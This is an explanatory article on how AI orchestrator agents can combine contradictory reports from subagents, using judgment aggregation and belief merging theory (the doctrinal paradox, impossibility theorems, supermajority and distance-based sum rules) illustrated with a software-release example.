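# Combining conflicting reports from multiple AI tools and subagents

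## What happens when an AI agent's tools and subagents contradict each other?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as searching files, running code or querying a database, and uses the results to choose its next step. An agent with a large task often splits it up and hands the parts to other agents. It then receives several reports on the same situation, and sometimes has to reach a conclusion from reports that cannot all be true. Courts, committees and database engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, and their attempts to solve it produced two bodies of theory, judgment aggregation and belief merging.

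Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated review of a proposed software change. One agent, the *orchestrator*, assigns each subtask to a *subagent*, receives the reports and decides what to conclude from them. A subagent is an AI agent with its own instructions and its own context (the text its model has in view). In this review, one subagent looks for security vulnerabilities, another checks how much of the code the tests cover, and others look at style and architecture. Subagents in turn call *tools*, which are mostly ordinary programs, such as a test suite or a scanner that compares the software's components with a list of known vulnerabilities.

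A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether another agent's output is correct. Anthropic describes a loop in which the verifier either accepts the output or sends it back with feedback, until it accepts or the permitted attempts run out. Anthropic warns that a verifier without explicit criteria will approve whatever it gets.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Subagents* has Codex run one agent for each of six points, including security, bugs and unreliable tests. Codex waits for all six to finish, then combines their results into one response. OpenAI gives no rule for resolving disagreements between the agents.

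### How orchestrators merge reports today

The orchestrator receives a condensed report of each subagent's work. In the toolkit documented in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the parent agent receives a subagent's final message but not its tool calls or their results. A test log of several thousand lines can therefore reach the parent as just "tests pass". The parent may then summarise the message again in its own answer. Some systems pass on more. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a subagent typically returns a short summary, any relevant files or references, and the error messages if its run failed.

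The next step is to combine the digests. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 works up to 4 May 2026 and sorted an orchestrator's choices into five types: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to aggregate, and when to stop. Zhang lists two methods under aggregation. In M-GRPO, a separate main agent reads the subagents' summaries and continues from them. In Context-Folding, combining results is one of the agent's actions. Both merge results by having a language model write a summary, which Zhang calls "lossy and uncalibrated" because it drops details that can't be recovered from it, and the confidence of its wording may not match how often such statements are true. Zhang found no aggregator among the surveyed works that models the uncertainty of the subagents' claims, for example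 by combining them with Bayes' rule.

That finding is narrower than it may sound, because Zhang chose the works by hand, favoring systems that learn through reinforcement learning, and states that the pool is not exhaustive. Two methods are weak evidence for a claim about orchestrators in general, and companies publish little about how their own products merge results. Still, systems outside Zhang's list mostly fit the pattern of a language model that reads everything and then decides. In *ORCH* (2026), three models each write a free-form analysis, and a merger agent turns these into one choice, which may be one that none of them made. In *Learning What to Retain* (2026), a model receives a final prompt to weigh the other agents' analyses, find errors and commit to the single most reliable answer, but it has to work out for itself what makes an answer reliable.

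In *ODSA* (2026), by contrast, the orchestrator never writes a solution itself and can only accept one that a worker wrote, so the result is always as coherent as that worker's solution. Its verifier sees only the problem and the proposed solution. This design avoids the lossy summary, but the orchestrator cannot combine two half-correct answers into a correct one. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, reports a common failure that is more basic than bad merging, in which an agent waits for its helpers and then ignores what they return.

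Since Zhang's cut-off, researchers have begun to include uncertainty estimates in what agents exchange. Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate an answer's uncertainty at the level of its meaning rather than from the probabilities a model gives to its words. On tasks prone to ambiguity or hallucination, using this estimate in orchestration made outcomes more reliable. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), each agent in a chain passes on its subtask, answer, reasons and a number *c* between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The number is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of answers with *c* = 0.8 are right. The gap that Zhang found in May had therefore started to narrow by autumn, although in the second system a language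 model still has to interpret the numbers.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Reports can seem to clash for quite different reasons, and merging is the right response to only some of them.

The simplest case is a direct contradiction on one claim. For example, two subagents run the tests on the same version of the software, and one reports that they pass while the other reports that they fail, so one of the subagents is wrong.

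Several reports can also conflict as a group even when no two of them contradict each other. Suppose a team counts a release as safe exactly when the tests pass and the scan finds no known vulnerabilities. One subagent reports that the tests pass, another that the scan found no known vulnerabilities, and a third that the release is not safe. Any two of these reports can be true together. A release can be unsafe despite passing tests if the scan found a vulnerability, or despite a clean scan if a test failed. But the three reports cannot all be true, and an orchestrator that compared them only two at a time would miss the conflict.

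Other contradictions can be resolved by checking the dates of the reports. If the tests failed on Monday's version and pass on Tuesday's, after a repair, both reports are correct, and the orchestrator should use Tuesday's. It should not put them to a vote, since three old reports of the failure would outvote one new report of the repair. Language models can also be outdated, because their knowledge stops at some point. *Agent-centric Information Access* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system may keep ranking a model with medical knowledge from 2022 as an expert, because of its past performance, even when the question is about a treatment breakthrough from 2024. An agent's own notes go stale as well. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) distinguishes what an agent has stored from what it currently sees, because the world may have changed since the agent last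 looked.

Finally, two reports may answer different questions. For example, a scanner may find no *known* vulnerabilities while a reviewer who reads the code finds a new one in the login page. Both can be right, because the scanner doesn't check for new ones. The reports seem to conflict only if the orchestrator treats both as answers to a broad question like "Is the code secure?" Wu and Gartner describe how this happens when agents exchange summaries and one leaves out a distinction that another needs, so the receiving agent gets text that reads well but conveys the wrong meaning.

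Merging methods address only direct contradictions and joint impossibilities. Restating each claim with its version and the exact question it answers resolves the other apparent conflicts, leaving nothing to merge. The orchestrator has to sort the conflicts before merging, but summaries tend to drop the details it needs to do so. For example, if one subagent reports "tests pass" and another reports "tests fail", and neither gives a version number, the orchestrator cannot tell whether the reports contradict each other or the code was fixed between test runs.

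### The vocabulary of merging

Describing merging methods exactly requires a few terms. The *agenda* is the set of claims on which the orchestrator needs an answer. A *report* is one source's answer on each of those claims: true, false or no opinion. A scanner that crashed halfway has given no opinion, which is different from "false". The *profile* is the list of all reports. If two subagents return the same report, it appears twice, so the orchestrator can count how many sources support an answer. A *constraint* is a logical or arithmetical relation between claims that the merged answer must respect, such as the rule that the items on an invoice add up to its total. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns a profile into a merged answer.

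In symbols, roughly those of Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*:

- The agenda is *X* = {φ₁, …, φₘ}, where each φ is a claim.
- The report of source *i* is a function γᵢ from *X* to {1, 0, ?}, for true, false and no opinion. With the claims in a fixed order it is just a row of such marks, for instance (1, 0, ?).
- The profile of *n* sources is Γ = (γ₁, …, γₙ).
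- The constraint is a formula μ.
- An aggregation rule *F* takes Γ and μ and returns *F*(Γ, μ), a set of one or more merged answers. Some rules leave ties, which is why the result is a set.

An answer is *consistent* if it can be true together with μ, and *complete* if it contains no "?".

Judgment aggregation and belief merging developed mostly separately. Judgment aggregation began in law, when Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed out in 1986 that a court can reach inconsistent findings even when each judge reasons consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces earlier observations of the problem to the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Philosophers, political theorists and economists later took it up, and in 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved the first general theorem about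 which aggregation rules are impossible. Belief merging began in computer science, where engineers needed to combine databases, sensor readings or expert opinions into one consistent store. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez gave it its standard form between 1998 and 2002. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) presents belief merging as a principled alternative to majority schemes when sources hold incompatible beliefs.

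Judgment aggregation takes answers to a fixed list of questions and normally requires each person's answers to be consistent. Belief merging has no preset list and takes everything a source believes. If a source's beliefs break the constraint, belief merging still takes them into account, although they cannot become the outcome.

Asking subagents a fixed list of questions can miss conclusions that follow from their combined beliefs. In an example adapted from Everaere and colleagues, two subagents have each established that the fault lies in the login module, the payment module, or both. A third has established that if the payment module is faulty, so is the login module. If asked whether the login module is faulty, each has to answer "no opinion". But their combined beliefs imply that it is, because at least one of the modules is faulty, and a faulty payment module would mean a faulty login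 module too.

The same loss occurs with language models. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compared two ways of combining information from separate agents. In a compatibility task, agents reported probabilities and a formula pooled them, which gave 44 correct predictions out of 60 with each of three models. When a fixed rule instead forwarded the underlying specifications to a language model, it got all 60 right. Two of the three models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so their 16 misses came from information the probabilities left out, not from bad estimates. But in a monitoring task, where the agents' private readings were independent given the machine's state and the evidence they shared, the pooled reports of those two models recovered the exact joint answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. Whether answers alone are enough depends on how the pieces of evidence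 are related, and an orchestrator may not have that information when it decides what to ask for.

### The release case

Suppose now that an orchestrator has to decide whether to release a piece of software. Its agenda has three claims:

- *p*: the tests pass on the current version.
- *q*: the scan finds no known vulnerability.
- *r*: the release is safe.

The constraint is that *r* holds if and only if *p* and *q* both hold, written *r* ↔ (*p* ∧ *q*). A real team would want a fuller policy before shipping anything, but this simple one makes the logic easier to follow. Of the eight possible combinations of truth values for (*p*, *q*, *r*), four satisfy the constraint: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0).

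Three subagents, A, B and C, each examine the tests and the scan for the same version and report on all three claims.

| Subagent | *p*: tests pass | *q*: no known vulnerability | *r*: release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each report satisfies the constraint, so none of the subagents has reasoned badly from its own findings. All three checked the same version and answered the same questions, so differences in version or question can't explain the conflict. B and C agree that the release is unsafe but disagree about why. B reports a vulnerability and passing tests, while C reports a failed test and a clean scan. Since the three reports are complete and all different, at most one is entirely right, and possibly none is. If the tests fail and the scan also finds a vulnerability, the truth is (0,0,0), which none of the subagents reported.

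Kornhauser and Sager describe this pattern in a court where three judges decide whether a contract forbade an action, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. The judges' votes match those in the table. The release case differs in a way that matters for evaluating a rule. People can argue about what a contract forbade, but someone can check whether a given version passes its tests.

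An orchestrator's merged answer should meet three requirements. It should be consistent, because an answer that violates the constraint gives no usable instruction about the release. Counting votes on each claim separately does not guarantee this. The answer should also be true, which is a stricter requirement because all four permitted combinations are consistent but only one describes the software. Finally, no single source should be able to manipulate the answer by misreporting what it found. Everaere and colleagues call the last two requirements truth-tracking and strategy-proofness, and list them among the questions that belief merging shares with voting theory.

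An orchestrator can easily have some of these without the others. One that always answered (0,0,0), blocking every release, would be consistent and no subagent could influence it, but it would be right only about software that fails both checks. One that always copied A would be as accurate as A and consistent whenever A was, but A could make it conclude anything.

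## Why can voting on each claim produce a contradiction?

An obvious way to merge the three reports in the release case is *claim-by-claim majority*, which accepts each claim that more than half the reports accept.

| | *p*: tests pass | *q*: no known vulnerability | *r*: release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | A, B | A, C | A |
| Reject | C | B | B, C |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The merged answer is (1,1,0), meaning the tests pass, the scan is clean, and the release is not safe. This combination violates the constraint, even though each of the three reports satisfies it.

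The contradiction arises because a different majority decides each claim. A and B accept *p*, A and C accept *q*, and B and C reject *r*. No subagent belongs to all three majorities, so no subagent holds all three judgments in the merged answer. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) shows that, under this constraint, the contradiction arises exactly when more than half the reports accept *p* and more than half accept *q*, but fewer than half accept both.

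With more checks, voting on each one can contradict even a unanimous conclusion. Suppose the team also requires the software's licences to be in order, and each of three subagents finds one failure, each in a different check. Every check then passes by two votes to one, although all three subagents report that the release is unsafe.

Kornhauser named the court version of the release case the *doctrinal paradox* in 1992, according to Alabert and Farré. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit coined the term *discursive dilemma* to stress that the problem can arise in any group that needs a common position on several connected claims. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, but Mongin (2012) insists on keeping them apart in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*. In the doctrinal paradox, the court reaches one verdict by voting on the reasons and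 a different one by voting on the verdict directly. The discursive dilemma is that the group's judgments as a whole are inconsistent, whichever of them count as reasons. Most of the later theory developed from Pettit's version.

Panels of language models already vote this way. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models judge each assertion separately, and the majority verdict is final. This can't produce a contradiction if the assertions are logically independent.

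### Which constraints are safe

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, worked out exactly which constraints claim-by-claim majority can be trusted with. Any constraint can take the form of a list of clauses that must all hold, each clause being a set of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Majority voting never breaks the constraint if some such list has at most two claims in every clause, and otherwise it sometimes does. The release constraint becomes:

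- not *r*, or *p*
- not *r*, or *q*
- not *p*, or not *q*, or *r*

The third clause causes the trouble. To see why the first two are safe, suppose the merged answer broke the first one, accepting *r* and rejecting *p*. More than half the reports would then accept *r*, and more than half would reject *p*. Two groups that each hold more than half the reports must overlap, so at least one report would itself accept *r* and reject *p*, and that report would break the constraint. With three claims the argument fails, because three majorities need not share a member. (It also needs an odd number of reports, so that there are no ties.)

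Grandi shows that the voting paradox published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 has the same structure. Suppose three subagents rank three candidate repairs from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. These preferences break a constraint that again involves three claims: anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z.

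An orchestrator that knows its constraints can therefore check in advance whether counting votes is safe. Repairing the answer afterwards is harder. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proposes keeping the largest set of claims that can be true together. In the release case, dropping any one of the three verdicts restores consistency, so three sets tie for largest and the orchestrator still has to choose among them.

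### Numbers have the same problem

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give an example with three economic experts who all accept that GDP equals output per worker times the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
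| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's output per worker times their number of workers equals their GDP estimate, but this doesn't hold for the medians. The median output per worker (106 thousand) times the median number of workers (26 million) is 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Averages don't match either, since the average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

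Averaging does keep sums consistent, because the average of the totals equals the total of the averages, but taking medians may not. If three subagents count critical and minor bugs and report 0 and 3, 3 and 0, and 1 and 1, respectively, the median counts are 1 and 1, but the median total is 3, not 2. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultation, takes the median of three model judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot move the result much. Panels like this are protected against outliers, but their median total may not equal the sum of the median parts.

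### Why no rule meets every demand

A cleverer rule might seem able to avoid all this. Dietrich and List prove that none can, given six conditions that look reasonable one at a time. In the vocabulary of reports and claims, where a claim may also be a number to estimate, the conditions are:

- **Universality:** the rule accepts every possible profile of consistent reports.
- **Collective rationality:** the merged answer is itself a complete and consistent report.
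- **Anonymity:** swapping which source gave which report changes nothing.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** when the sources split into two camps, each behind a single report, the rule favours neither report for its content. If a camp wins with one report against the other, it would also win if the two camps exchanged reports.
- **Issuewise independence:** the merged answer on a claim depends only on what the sources report about that claim.
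- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if a source switches to the report that is already the merged answer, the merged answer stays the same.

A problem is *non-simple* if some set of answers to three or more claims can't all be true together, but removing any one answer makes the rest consistent. The release case is non-simple because *p* = 1, *q* = 1, *r* = 0 is such a set. The GDP example is also non-simple because any two of the three medians can be right together, but all three cannot. Theorem 1 states that no aggregation rule satisfies all six conditions for any non-simple problem.

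For three subagents and the release constraint, the clash takes only a few steps to derive.

1. *Unanimous reports win.* Take any report that the rule returns for some profile. If the subagents switch to it one by one, monotonicity keeps it as the answer, so the rule returns it when all three submit it. Neutrality extends this to every report. By independence, whenever all three agree on a single claim, the merged answer agrees with them on it.
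2. *Two beat one.* Let two subagents report (1,1,1) and one report (1,0,0). All accept *p*, so the merged answer does too, and the constraint leaves only those two reports as possible answers. Suppose the lone subagent wins. By neutrality and anonymity, a lone (1,1,1) would then also win against two reports of (1,0,0). Now let one of those two switch to (1,1,1). Monotonicity keeps (1,1,1) as the answer, but this is the profile in which the lone (1,0,0) was supposed to win. So the two must win, and by neutrality they also win with the reports exchanged.
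3. *The rule is majority voting.* By independence, two votes against one now settle *q* and *r* in every profile, whatever else the subagents report. The same argument with (0,1,0) in place of (1,0,0) settles *p*. The rule has turned out to be claim-by-claim majority, which returns (1,1,0) in the release case and so breaks collective rationality.

With an even number of subagents, the conditions conflict sooner, because no rule can break a tie between two reports while treating all subagents equally and both reports equally.

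Dietrich and List regard independence and monotonicity as the most contestable of the six conditions and consider the other four hard to give up. Under independence, for example, the merged view of GDP must ignore what the experts think about employment, and it is unclear why it should. Their view of the other four may be right for committees of people, but an orchestrator has less reason to require anonymity when one source is a test suite and another is a language model that has skimmed the code.

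Giving up anonymity alone may not help much. List and Pettit proved the first theorem of this kind in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), assuming that the rule treats all sources alike. A later theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dietrich and List in 2007, drops anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity. It keeps universality, collective rationality and independence, and adds only that the rule must follow the sources wherever they all agree. On a sufficiently rich agenda, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, which copy one fixed source whatever the others report. Ranking three or more options is rich enough, and in that case the result yields Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about preferences.

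The court's agenda is not rich enough under the conditions the encyclopedia lists, although the encyclopedia also classes it as such. Consider the rule that accepts a claim if every report accepts it and rejects it otherwise. If all the reports accept *p* and *q*, they all accept *r* too, so the merged answer is always consistent, and no source is a dictator. Requiring votes for and against a claim to carry the same weight would exclude this rule and leave only dictatorships. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends these results to claims about what is possible or necessary.

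### The ways out and what they cost

Every practical method gives up at least one condition. In the release case the choice of method decides whether the software ships.

| Method | Merged answer (*p*, *q*, *r*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on *p* and *q*, derive *r* | (1,1,1) | Release |
| Vote on *r* only | (?,?,0) | Do not release |
| Fixed order *r*, *p*, *q* | (1,0,0) | Do not release |
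| More than two thirds needed either way | (?,?,?) | None |
| Accept only what all accept | (0,0,0) | Do not release |

The *premise-based procedure* takes majority votes on the premises, here *p* and *q*, and derives the conclusion from them. It breaks independence, since the merged view of *r* ignores the votes on *r*. In the example with the licence check, this procedure would release software that every subagent reported as unsafe. Someone also has to decide which claims are the premises. In the GDP example, any two figures determine the third, so an orchestrator could equally take the median GDP and the median number of workers and derive an output per worker of about 112 thousand euros, instead of using the median of 106 thousand.

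An orchestrator may be using this procedure without anyone having chosen it. If it asks its subagents only about the checks and works out *r* itself, no subagent votes on *r* and no contradiction appears, though the findings still conflict. List notes that committee procedures often conceal the pattern too.

The *conclusion-based procedure* takes a majority vote on *r* alone. It never contradicts itself because it gives no merged view of the premises. As a result, the engineers learn that they must not ship, but not what to repair, and B and C disagree about the repair. Which of the two procedures is more often right depends on how reliable the sources are and whether the premises are true.

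A *fixed order* generalises the premise-based procedure. The orchestrator takes a majority vote on each claim in turn, skipping any claim whose answer already follows from earlier results. If it starts with *r* and then takes *p*, it rejects *r*, accepts *p*, and must then reject *q*, although two of the three subagents found no vulnerability. The release case has six possible orders. Two lead to A's report, two to B's and two to C's, so whoever sets the order decides which report wins. An order can be justified by something about the claims, such as which of them the sources can check most directly, but then that reason, rather than the votes, resolves the contradiction.

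A *supermajority* rule gives up completeness to avoid contradictions. If the orchestrator accepts or rejects a claim only when more than two thirds of the reports agree, the merged answer can never break the release constraint. Fewer than a third of the reports oppose each verdict, so for any three verdicts, at least one report agrees with all of them. Since that report is consistent, the verdicts are too. Exactly two thirds is not enough, as the release case shows. The required share grows with the number of claims that can conflict together. For example, ten checks and a conclusion need more than ten elevenths. The orchestrator can also leave a claim open even though the claims it accepted imply it. With four reports of (1,1,1), (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), it accepts *p* and *q* at three quarters each but leaves *r* open at one half.

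Accepting a claim only if every report accepts it gives up neutrality. That bias may be welcome in a release gate, because a false alarm usually does less harm than shipping a vulnerability. But a single careless subagent can block every release. Here the merged answer also includes both a failed test and a vulnerability, though no subagent reported both.

One can also give up universality. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting is consistent if the sources can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, those that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. A, B and C can't be arranged this way. A would have to be at one end because it alone accepts *r*, but then B and C would both have to be in the one place next to it. People who disagree along a single political dimension may come close to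 this pattern, but an orchestrator can't count on its subagents to fit it.

The remaining option is to drop independence and compare whole reports. Distance-based merging, for example, chooses a consistent answer as close as possible to all the reports. However, a source may then gain influence over one claim by misreporting another, which independence would help to prevent.

### How often does the contradiction occur?

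With three subagents, the paradox arises under the release constraint only when one reports (1,1,1), another (1,0,0) and the third (0,1,0). This happens in 6 of the 64 possible profiles, so its probability is 9.4% if each subagent is equally likely to return any of the four permitted reports, independently of the others. List calculates a probability of 21.6% for 11 sources, approaching 25% as the number of sources grows. The limit is 25% because, with very many sources, *p* and *q* each win about half the time, so both win about a quarter of the time, while *r*, which only a quarter of the sources accept, almost always loses.

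Subagents that run the tests do better than chance, so List also considers sources that are right about each check with some probability *c*, independently for each check. Suppose the release is safe. A source accepts *r* only if it is right about both checks, which happens with probability *c*². If *c* is between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.71), most sources are right about each check but most are wrong about *r*, and the paradox becomes practically certain as the number of sources grows. If *c* is above 0.71, its probability approaches zero instead. With ten checks, the threshold rises to about 0.93. The probabilities are less extreme for small panels. With three sources and two checks, the formula gives about 13% at *c* = 0.7 and 4% at *c* = 0.9. If one of the checks really fails, the probability at *c* = 0.9 is about 0.4%.

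These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a source's errors on the two checks are independent. List notes that the paradox becomes much rarer if a source that errs on one check tends to err on the other too, perhaps because it examined the wrong version. The paradox disappears if the errors always coincide.

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, extended the analysis to any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and thresholds other than one half. In their model an adversary assigns each of *n* sources a probability distribution over reports, chosen from a fixed set, and the sources then report independently. Every combination of answers to the premises must have at least some minimum probability. The highest likelihood of the paradox that the adversary can bring about then behaves in one of four ways:

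- It is zero if no profile of *n* reports produces the paradox, as with a single source.
- Otherwise it shrinks exponentially with *n* if every mixture of the allowed distributions points to a consistent answer, however any exact ties fall.
- Failing that, it shrinks like 1/√*n* if the conclusion merely repeats or negates one premise and the two have matching thresholds.
- In all remaining cases it does not shrink towards zero.

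The lowest likelihood follows the same pattern, except that one suitable mixture is enough to make it shrink exponentially. Under the release constraint, the likelihood of the paradox shrinks exponentially if each source has a 64% or 70% chance of reporting that both checks pass. The paradox persists if the adversary can choose only between a distribution that makes all four reports equally likely and one that gives A's, B's and C's reports 32% each. The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, so List's exact formula is more useful for an orchestrator with three or five subagents.

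There is little evidence from real decisions. Liu and Xia point out that the classic cases come from courts and similar bodies, where decisions are rare and often private. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, suggests that people outside courts mostly avoid the problem by talking until they agree. List cites a study of a 1990 California referendum in which people voted separately on three environmental proposals. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported the combination that won. If a further decision had depended on exactly that combination, a direct vote on that decision would presumably have contradicted the result of the separate votes.

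No published study appears to have measured how often panels of language models produce the paradox. The theoretical rates don't apply directly, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) addresses this problem. Since the paradox needs at least three different reports, sources that mostly repeat one another should produce it less often.

The closest studies don't measure how often this paradox occurs. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks for contradictions among one model's answers to related questions, which would make a report inconsistent before any merging began. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) had three specialist agents advise a final agent on whether to comply with, refuse or escalate a request. The specialists disagreed in 27% to 84% of the 2,400 cases, depending on the model,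 and a lone specialist's recommendation sometimes had more influence than it would have had in an equal vote. But each specialist examined a different question, so there were no majorities on the separate premises to compare with the final decision. To count cases of the paradox, researchers would need to have several models answer every question on an agenda with a stated constraint, and keep each model's answers. Some evaluation panels already record every judge's verdicts, so they mainly lack the constraint.

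## How does distance-based merging find a consistent answer?

Distance-based merging considers only the answers that satisfy the constraint and keeps whichever is closest to the reports as a whole. The result therefore fits the constraint even if the reports violate it.

The method comes from belief merging, and Gabriella Pigozzi brought it to judgment aggregation in 2006. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews the theory for equally reliable sources. The examples below also assume equal reliability, although an orchestrator can weight its sources. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* uses belief merging with language models, and mentions a 2017 project that adapted merging rules for medical decision support.

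### The method in four steps

1. List the answers that satisfy the constraint μ.
2. Measure the distance from each of these answers to each report. The usual measure is the *Hamming distance*, which is the number of claims on which the two differ.
3. Combine each answer's distances into one score, for instance by adding them up.
4. Keep the answer with the lowest score, or all of them if several tie.

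With Hamming distance *d* and addition, this gives the *sum rule*, under which *F*(Γ, μ) contains the answers ω that minimize *d*(ω, γ₁) + … + *d*(ω, γₙ) among those that satisfy μ.

In the release case, A reported (1,1,1), B reported (1,0,0) and C reported (0,1,0). The table gives the distances for all eight combinations of (*p*, *q*, *r*), including those the constraint forbids.

| Answer | Permitted? | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Total |
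|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| (1,1,0) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1,0,1) | no | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| (1,0,0) | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| (0,1,1) | no | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| (0,1,0) | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| (0,0,1) | no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (0,0,0) | yes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The answer that claim-by-claim majority gave, (1,1,0), has the lowest total, 3, but the constraint rules it out. Among the four permitted answers, the three that the subagents submitted tie at 4. The sum rule has restored consistency but hasn't settled whether to release the software, because one of the tied answers is in favor and the other two are against.

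A report can leave some claims open. Step 2 then takes the distance to the nearest complete answer that the report allows, so a "?" adds nothing to the distance. Suppose a fourth source only runs the scan and finds a vulnerability, which makes its report (?,0,?). The totals become 5 for (1,1,1), 4 for (1,0,0), 5 for (0,1,0) and 5 for (0,0,0). B's report alone now has the lowest total, so the engineers know what to repair.

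The same definition also covers beliefs that don't fit a list of yes-or-no answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four medical experts assess vaccines A, B, C and D for people over 65. The first two believe that A and B work. The third believes that D works and A doesn't. The fourth believes that A works, and that C works if B does. The sum rule gives the result that all four vaccines work, because this contradicts only one opinion, the third expert's view of A. None of the experts had concluded that C works. It follows from the first two experts' belief that B works and the fourth's belief that C works if B does.

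A repair method that pools all the statements and keeps the largest consistent sets does worse on this example because it cannot decide whether vaccine A works, although three experts say it does and one denies it. Konieczny and Pino Pérez attribute this to the pooling, which discards how many sources support each statement.

### When the sum rule agrees with the majority

An answer's total in the table equals the number of individual votes it contradicts across all the claims. For example, (1,1,0) contradicts C's vote on *p*, B's vote on *q* and A's vote on *r*. The majority verdict on a claim contradicts the fewest votes on that claim, so no answer can have a lower total than the claim-by-claim majority. If the majority answer satisfies the constraint, the sum rule therefore returns it, and returns no other answer unless the vote on some claim was tied.

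If the majority answer breaks the constraint, the sum rule satisfies it by reversing the verdicts with the smallest total vote margin. In the release case, reversing any one of the three verdicts is enough, and each passed by a single vote, so there is a three-way tie.

Larger panels usually have unequal margins. Suppose that of seven subagents, three submit A's report, two B's and two C's. The majorities again accept *p* and *q* and reject *r*. The margins are three votes on *p*, three on *q* and one on *r*, so the sum rule reverses *r* and the software ships. If one subagent moves from A's report to B's, the majority answer stays the same, but *q* now has the smallest margin. The sum rule therefore reverses *q*, which reports a vulnerability and blocks the release.

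An example adapted from Everaere and colleagues shows why it can make sense to let the verdict on one claim depend on votes about others. Six subagents investigate an outage, and all agree that at least one of five modules is faulty. Two blame only the login module, and the other four each blame a different one of the remaining modules. A majority therefore clears each module, but together these verdicts contradict the unanimous claim that at least one is faulty. Reversing the verdict on the login module adds a net two disagreements with the subagents' votes, reversing the verdict on any other module adds four, and rejecting the unanimous claim adds six. The sum rule therefore blames the login module.

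Suppose instead that four subagents find no fault and two blame all five modules. The vote on the login module is still four to two in its favour, but the majority answer is now consistent, and the sum rule clears the module. A rule that satisfied independence would have to treat the login module the same way in both cases.

The sum rule also does better than the premise-based procedure in the licence check example, where each of three subagents finds a different check failing. Reversing the unanimous verdict on *r* adds three to the total distance, while reversing the majority verdict on a check adds one. The three submitted reports tie for the smallest total, and the release is unsafe in all of them. The orchestrator can therefore tell that it must not ship, but not which check to repair.

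### What a merging rule has to guarantee

Konieczny and Pino Pérez set out nine postulates, IC0 to IC8, that any reasonable merging rule should satisfy. "IC" stands for integrity constraint, their name for μ.

| Demand | Postulate | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | IC0 | Every merged answer satisfies the constraint. |
| | IC1 | If any answer satisfies the constraint, the rule returns at least one. |
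| Faithfulness to the reports | IC2 | If some permitted answers fit every report, the rule returns exactly those. |
| | IC3 | Only the content of the reports and the constraint matters, not their wording or order. |
| Fairness | IC4 | When the rule merges two reports that both respect the constraint, its result is compatible with both or with neither. |
| Combining groups | IC5 | An answer that two groups of sources each reach separately is also an answer for the two groups together. |
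| | IC6 | If the two groups have any answers in common, the joint result contains no others. |
| Stricter constraints | IC7 | If the constraint becomes stricter, merged answers that still satisfy it remain merged answers. |
| | IC8 | If any merged answers survive the stricter constraint, no new ones join them. |

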